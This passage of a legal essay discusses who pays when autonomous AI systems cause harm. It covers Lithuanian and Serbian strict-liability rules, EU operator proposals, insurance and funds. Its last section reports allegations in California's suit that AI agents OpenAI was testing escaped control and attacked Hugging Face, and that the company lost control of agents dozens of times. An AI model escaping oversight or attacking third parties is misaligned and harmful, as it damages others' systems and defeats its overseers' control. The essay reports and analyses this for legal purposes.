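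The Commission announced in February 2025 that it planned to withdraw the proposal. It saw "no foreseeable agreement" among member states, according to Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025). That May, the European Parliament's internal market committee called the proposal premature and unnecessary. The Commission approved the withdrawal in July and made it official on 6 October 2025 in its *Withdrawal of Commission Proposals* (2025). A claim against the shop therefore still depends on national law. A Lithuanian article, *Nesutartinės atsakomybės už dirbtinį intelektą reglamentavimo ES aspektai* (2024), had argued that a single EU regulation would best fill this gap, but that member states lacked the political will.

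Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that by October 2026 EU lawmakers were arguing over whether to bring the rules back. One Green member said, "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative." The example is a little odd, since product liability has covered phone chargers for decades and is about to cover AI software.

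Recent incidents with AI agents are a better reason for new rules. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, notes that they have intensified the debate over who is responsible when a system causes harm during testing, before it goes on sale. Under the new directive, a manufacturer escapes liability if it can show that it neither marketed the product nor put it into service, so a developer whose unreleased system harms a stranger may have a complete defense.

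## Should whoever profits from a risky AI system pay for its harm?

If the robot was not defective and nobody was careless, the only kind of rule the pedestrian can still try is strict liability for dangerous things, such as cars and explosives. In Lithuania, where Čerka and colleagues practice and teach, this rule is article 6.270 of the Civil Code. It makes whoever controls a "source of greater danger", an especially risky thing or activity, strictly liable for the harm it causes.

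### Which machines are dangerous enough?

The Code gives only examples of such sources, because no list could be complete. Lithuania's Supreme Court therefore applies two tests, which Juočeris sets out. The thing must create a very high risk of harm, and it must be a risk that precautions cannot remove. People who control such things must still be careful, but being careful doesn't free them from liability, because a real danger remains even when they act as safely as possible.

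A self-driving car passes both tests because it is heavy and fast, and its passenger has no influence over its decisions. A voice assistant such as Apple's Siri fails the first test when someone asks it about the weather, because a wrong answer is unlikely to cause serious harm, even if its developers can't explain it. Unpredictability helps a victim meet only the second test. The first depends on what harm the system can do to people, so courts have to look at each system separately.

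The delivery robot is a borderline case, and a court could reasonably decide either way. It probably passes the second test, because even if the shop read the route log every evening, the robot could still learn a bad route the next morning. But it is the size of a suitcase and moves at walking speed, so it will rarely kill anyone. Cvetković (2025), in *Black Box as a Justification for Strict Liability for AI-Related Damage*, reports a proposal to base liability on a device's size, speed and surroundings, whether or not AI controls it. Under that proposal, the robot's size and speed would help the shop's case, but its surroundings would help the pedestrian's, because it shares narrow paths with people who never agreed to the risk.

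She might do better under the Serbian rules on dangerous objects, which Cvetković also discusses. Serbian courts consider context, so even a ladder can be a dangerous object if it is badly placed. By that reasoning, a robot that is harmless in an open square could be dangerous in a blind passage. Serbian law also presumes that a dangerous object caused the damage, whereas a Lithuanian victim has to prove it. The presumption would hardly help someone whom the robot visibly knocked over, but it could help a great deal if the harm came from software.

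If the robot does qualify, the defendant can escape liability under article 6.270 only by proving that the harm resulted from force majeure, or from the victim's own intent or gross negligence. A learned shortcut is hardly force majeure, because the robot normally works by learning shortcuts, and walking out of a back gate is not gross negligence.

### Who controls a machine that steers itself?

Under article 6.270, the controller pays, meaning whoever holds the dangerous thing as owner, as trustee or on some other lawful basis. The courts also look at who actually has and uses it.

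Rimkutė and Povylius (2021), in *Civilinė ir baudžiamoji atsakomybė už savivaldžių automobilių sukeltą žalą*, a paper on self-driving cars, ask whether someone who only enters a destination still controls the car. They conclude that this person does, because using the car is enough, even without driving it. They also note that the Civil Code lets a person control a thing through someone else who must follow instructions, and they extend this to control through the car itself. That extension is a little strained, since the car is the thing being controlled, not a second person, but their conclusion doesn't depend on it.

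The robot's controller is then most likely the shop, which holds it under a lease and sends it out every morning. Juočeris similarly treats a drone's owner, not its programmer, as the controller. The developer would owe nothing under this rule.

The leasing firm's liability may depend on the lease. Rimkutė and Povylius note that Lithuanian law distinguishes renting out a vehicle with driving and maintenance from renting out the vehicle alone. They place a robotaxi company in the first group, because Lithuanian traffic law treats the actions of self-driving equipment as driving. The company would therefore pay for an accident unless the passenger was at fault. If the leasing firm ran the robot's navigation and did the repairs, a court might treat the firm like the robotaxi company and the shop like its passenger. Two identical robots could then have different controllers, and the pedestrian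 could not tell who controlled each one without reading the leases.

### The deep pocket approach

Two main arguments justify making people pay for harm even when they were careful, and they can make different people liable. The older one, which Rimkutė and Povylius trace to the nineteenth century, is that people who knowingly take up an activity that nobody can fully control accept the consequences. This reasoning applies to the shop. In the twentieth century, American lawyers developed the deep pocket approach, under which whoever runs a profitable but dangerous activity should pay for the harm, because they gain from the activity and are best placed to manage the risk and cover the loss.

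The abstract of the 2015 article mentions strict liability but not deep pockets, so it does not show whether Čerka and colleagues supported the deep-pockets approach. Rimkutė and Povylius note that this approach may place liability on someone other than the user. A car's manufacturer is responsible for the software that drives it and may be better able to manage the risk, so lawmakers could amend article 6.270 to make the manufacturer the controller. Rimkutė and Povylius add that strict product liability would then matter less.

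The approach combines control, benefit and money, which do not always go together. In the delivery robot example, they are spread over three businesses:

| | Control of the risk | Benefit | Ability to pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Designs how every robot learns; can correct it later if it keeps access | Sale price, perhaps also fees and data | Varies, but it can spread the cost over all the robots it sells |
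| Owner (leasing firm) | Little beyond repairs and the terms of the lease | Rent | Usually good; it can add insurance to the rent |
| User (shop) | Chooses where and when the robot runs; may be able to check its routes | Cheaper deliveries every day | Poor for a small shop without insurance |

The name "deep pocket" is somewhat misleading, because the developer might be a start-up and the shop part of a supermarket chain. Wealth seems the weakest of the three reasons for choosing a defendant, since insurance can provide the money. Control should probably count most, because preventing harm takes someone who can redesign the robot or check its route log.

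Cvetković gives more weight to benefit. He suggests that the law treat creating AI systems as a dangerous activity and make whoever mainly profits from it pay for the harm. He sees a difficulty with free systems, whose users provide personal data instead of money. It is also hard to tell who mainly profits from the robot, even though everyone pays for it in money. The developer earned most of its profit on the day of sale, while the shop saves a courier's wages every day.

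### Frontend and backend operators

In October 2020, the European Parliament asked the European Commission to propose a regulation that would make the operators of AI systems liable, arguing that they can best identify and reduce the risk. Juočeris gives the definitions of two kinds of operator, frontend and backend. Both have some control over the risk of running the system. A frontend operator also benefits from running it, while a backend operator continuously defines the technology's features and supplies data and essential support.

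The frontend operator is much the same as the controller in Lithuanian law, but the backend operator would be new there. Juočeris welcomes the addition because he thinks it unfair to make only the user pay for harm caused by a technical fault, when the user may have taken every precaution.

The Parliament wanted strict liability and compulsory insurance for high-risk systems, which the regulation would list. For other systems, it wanted fault liability with a presumption of fault. So the pedestrian could rely on strict liability only if the list included sidewalk robots. If it did, the shop would have to pay as frontend operator. The leasing firm would probably be neither kind of operator, since it collects rent but has little control over the risk.

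The developer would be a backend operator if it kept updating the robots and processing their data. The Parliament generally wanted victims to be able to claim the full amount from any operator, but it applied the product liability rules instead to backend operators that also manufactured the product. The robot's developer would therefore pay only if the robot was defective, and the shop would bear the cost of an accident that was nobody's fault. A company that retrained the robots each night but had not made them would be liable alongside the shop. The proposal would get the pedestrian paid, but it would shift less of the cost to the business that designed the learning than its definitions suggest.

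The Commission did not take up this plan, and based its AI Liability Directive, since withdrawn, on fault instead.

### Insurance and compensation funds

Rimkutė and Povylius expect compulsory motor insurance to cover self-driving cars and solve at least part of the compensation problem. Under a similar scheme for delivery robots, the shop could not legally send one out without insurance. After the accident, the shop's insurer would pay the pedestrian, and could then try to recover the money from the developer if the robot was defective.

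Suppose 10,000 insured robots injure 20 people a year, and each injury costs €15,000 on average. The claims come to €300,000 a year, or €30 per robot, before the insurer's expenses and profit. Even a small shop could afford that, but without insurance it would find it harder to pay for one very serious injury.

Real premiums would be harder to set, because insurers have little accident data on new robots. Insurance also works best when accidents are independent, but one bad software update could make thousands of robots dangerous on the same day. An insurer might respond by charging more or limiting its cover.

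Compulsory insurance does not replace strict liability, because a liability policy pays only what the policyholder owes. If the shop owes nothing when it is not at fault, its insurer owes nothing either.

A compensation fund could pay even if nobody was liable. Cvetković describes the French idea of spreading certain risks over society through social security, insurance and dedicated funds. The pedestrian would have to show that a robot injured her, but not who controlled it, which would help most if the robot had driven away and couldn't be identified. Cvetković notes that it remains unresolved who should finance such a fund and whether developers would neglect safety if somebody else paid for accidents. A levy on each robot model that rose with the model's accident record would help with both problems, though it would need reliable accident reports.

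Cvetković's survey also describes a proposal for accidents involving several high-risk systems. The liable operator would pay the state, and the state would compensate the victims through insurance. Operators might pay a standard fee for each type of AI, and sensors in the machines would report accidents automatically. Operators would still bear the cost, but victims would not have to work out which of two colliding robots was to blame.

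### How far should strict liability go?

Cvetković supports strict liability mainly because some systems are too opaque for ordinary proof. He distinguishes "weak" black boxes, where experts can partly reconstruct which inputs mattered, from "strong" ones, where they cannot explain the result or predict the next one. People harmed by a strong black box can rarely prove negligence, and under strict liability they don't have to. Strict liability also gives businesses a reason to test thoroughly and use good data, since they pay for the harm their systems cause.

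Opacity alone does not quite justify making whoever profits from an AI system pay for its harm, since a presumption of fault would also relieve victims of proving fault. Making a business pay even after it has proved it was careful needs a further reason, for example that it exposed strangers to a risk for its own gain.

Cvetković would still not apply strict liability everywhere. It fits well when a cleaning robot injures a pedestrian, because the causal link is clear, but less well when a security flaw in a smart heating system helps a burglar, because the harm also depends on the burglar. He also reports the view that strict liability suits physical injury better than purely financial loss, where causes are harder to trace and claims could overwhelm the courts.

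Start-ups might avoid AI if they had to pay for harm that they could not foresee, which would leave the field to large corporations. Cvetković takes this concern seriously and mentions a cap on what small firms owe. But a cap would leave the most badly injured victims without full compensation unless a fund paid the rest. Without strict liability, the broken wrist costs just as much, but the pedestrian pays for it and in effect subsidizes the robot. The industry's best reply is that robots may also bring benefits for which nobody pays the developer, such as fewer vans on the road. That is an argument for a public subsidy, but it is hard to see why injured pedestrians should provide it.

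Cvetković also reports the objection that developers will take less care if care cannot save them from liability. This seems wrong for the party that pays, since a business that has to cover €300,000 of injuries a year saves money by spending €50,000 to prevent half of them. But if one party always pays, the others have less reason to take care, whether that means the developer improving the routing or the shop reading the log. Letting whoever pays recover a share from the others would give everyone some reason to take care, provided that the contracts between them don't exclude it.

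A harder objection is that a machine safer than a human should not face a stricter rule, a principle Cvetković calls AI neutrality. Suppose human couriers injure ten people per million deliveries, five of them through carelessness. Under vicarious liability, the shop pays only for the five careless injuries. If robots injure four people, the shop pays for all four under strict liability and has a reason to switch. But if robots injure six, the shop pays for six and may keep its couriers, even though robots would injure four fewer people. Strict liability discourages a safer machine only when the machine causes more injuries in total than humans cause through carelessness. Lawmakers could avoid the problem by making the shop strictly liable for couriers too, but few would probably want to.

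The American tort scholar Mark Geistfeld argued in 2026 that strict liability for enterprises could hurt victims through the cost of insurance. Businesses could add their premiums to their prices, so that customers pay for cover their own health insurance may already provide, and part of the premium goes to lawyers and claims handling. This is a serious worry where the likely victims are also the customers. It matters less for the pedestrian, who isn't a customer, although she too might be better off with health insurance if it costs much less than a lawsuit.

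### California's suit against OpenAI

Dividing responsibility is easier when one company is the developer, owner and user. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was in that position in July 2026, when AI agents it was testing attacked Hugging Face, an online platform for sharing AI models. About 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

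California sued on 16 November, alleging in the Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. According to the complaint, OpenAI missed or ignored signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it. The state also alleges that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

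California also says that these models behave unpredictably, which is consistent with calling the attack foreseeable. OpenAI may have had good reason to expect that its agents would attack somebody, even if it could not predict which company or how. The pedestrian could make a similar argument about a robot that learns routes.

OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit singles out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). This may help OpenAI argue that it was no more careless than its competitors, but not that the danger was unforeseeable.

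California's suit relies on the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws and does not test strict liability. It asks for court orders, restitution, the surrender of profits and penalties of $2,500 per violation for each defendant. California wants the profits because it considers OpenAI's conduct unlawful, whereas the deep pocket approach would make even a careful company pay. Under a rule like article 6.270, Hugging Face would not have to argue about foreseeability, but it would have to show that precautions could not have removed the risk. California alleges that OpenAI failed to take the precautions it should have taken. A week after the filing, The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reported only the state's allegations, and there is still no reported ruling on them.
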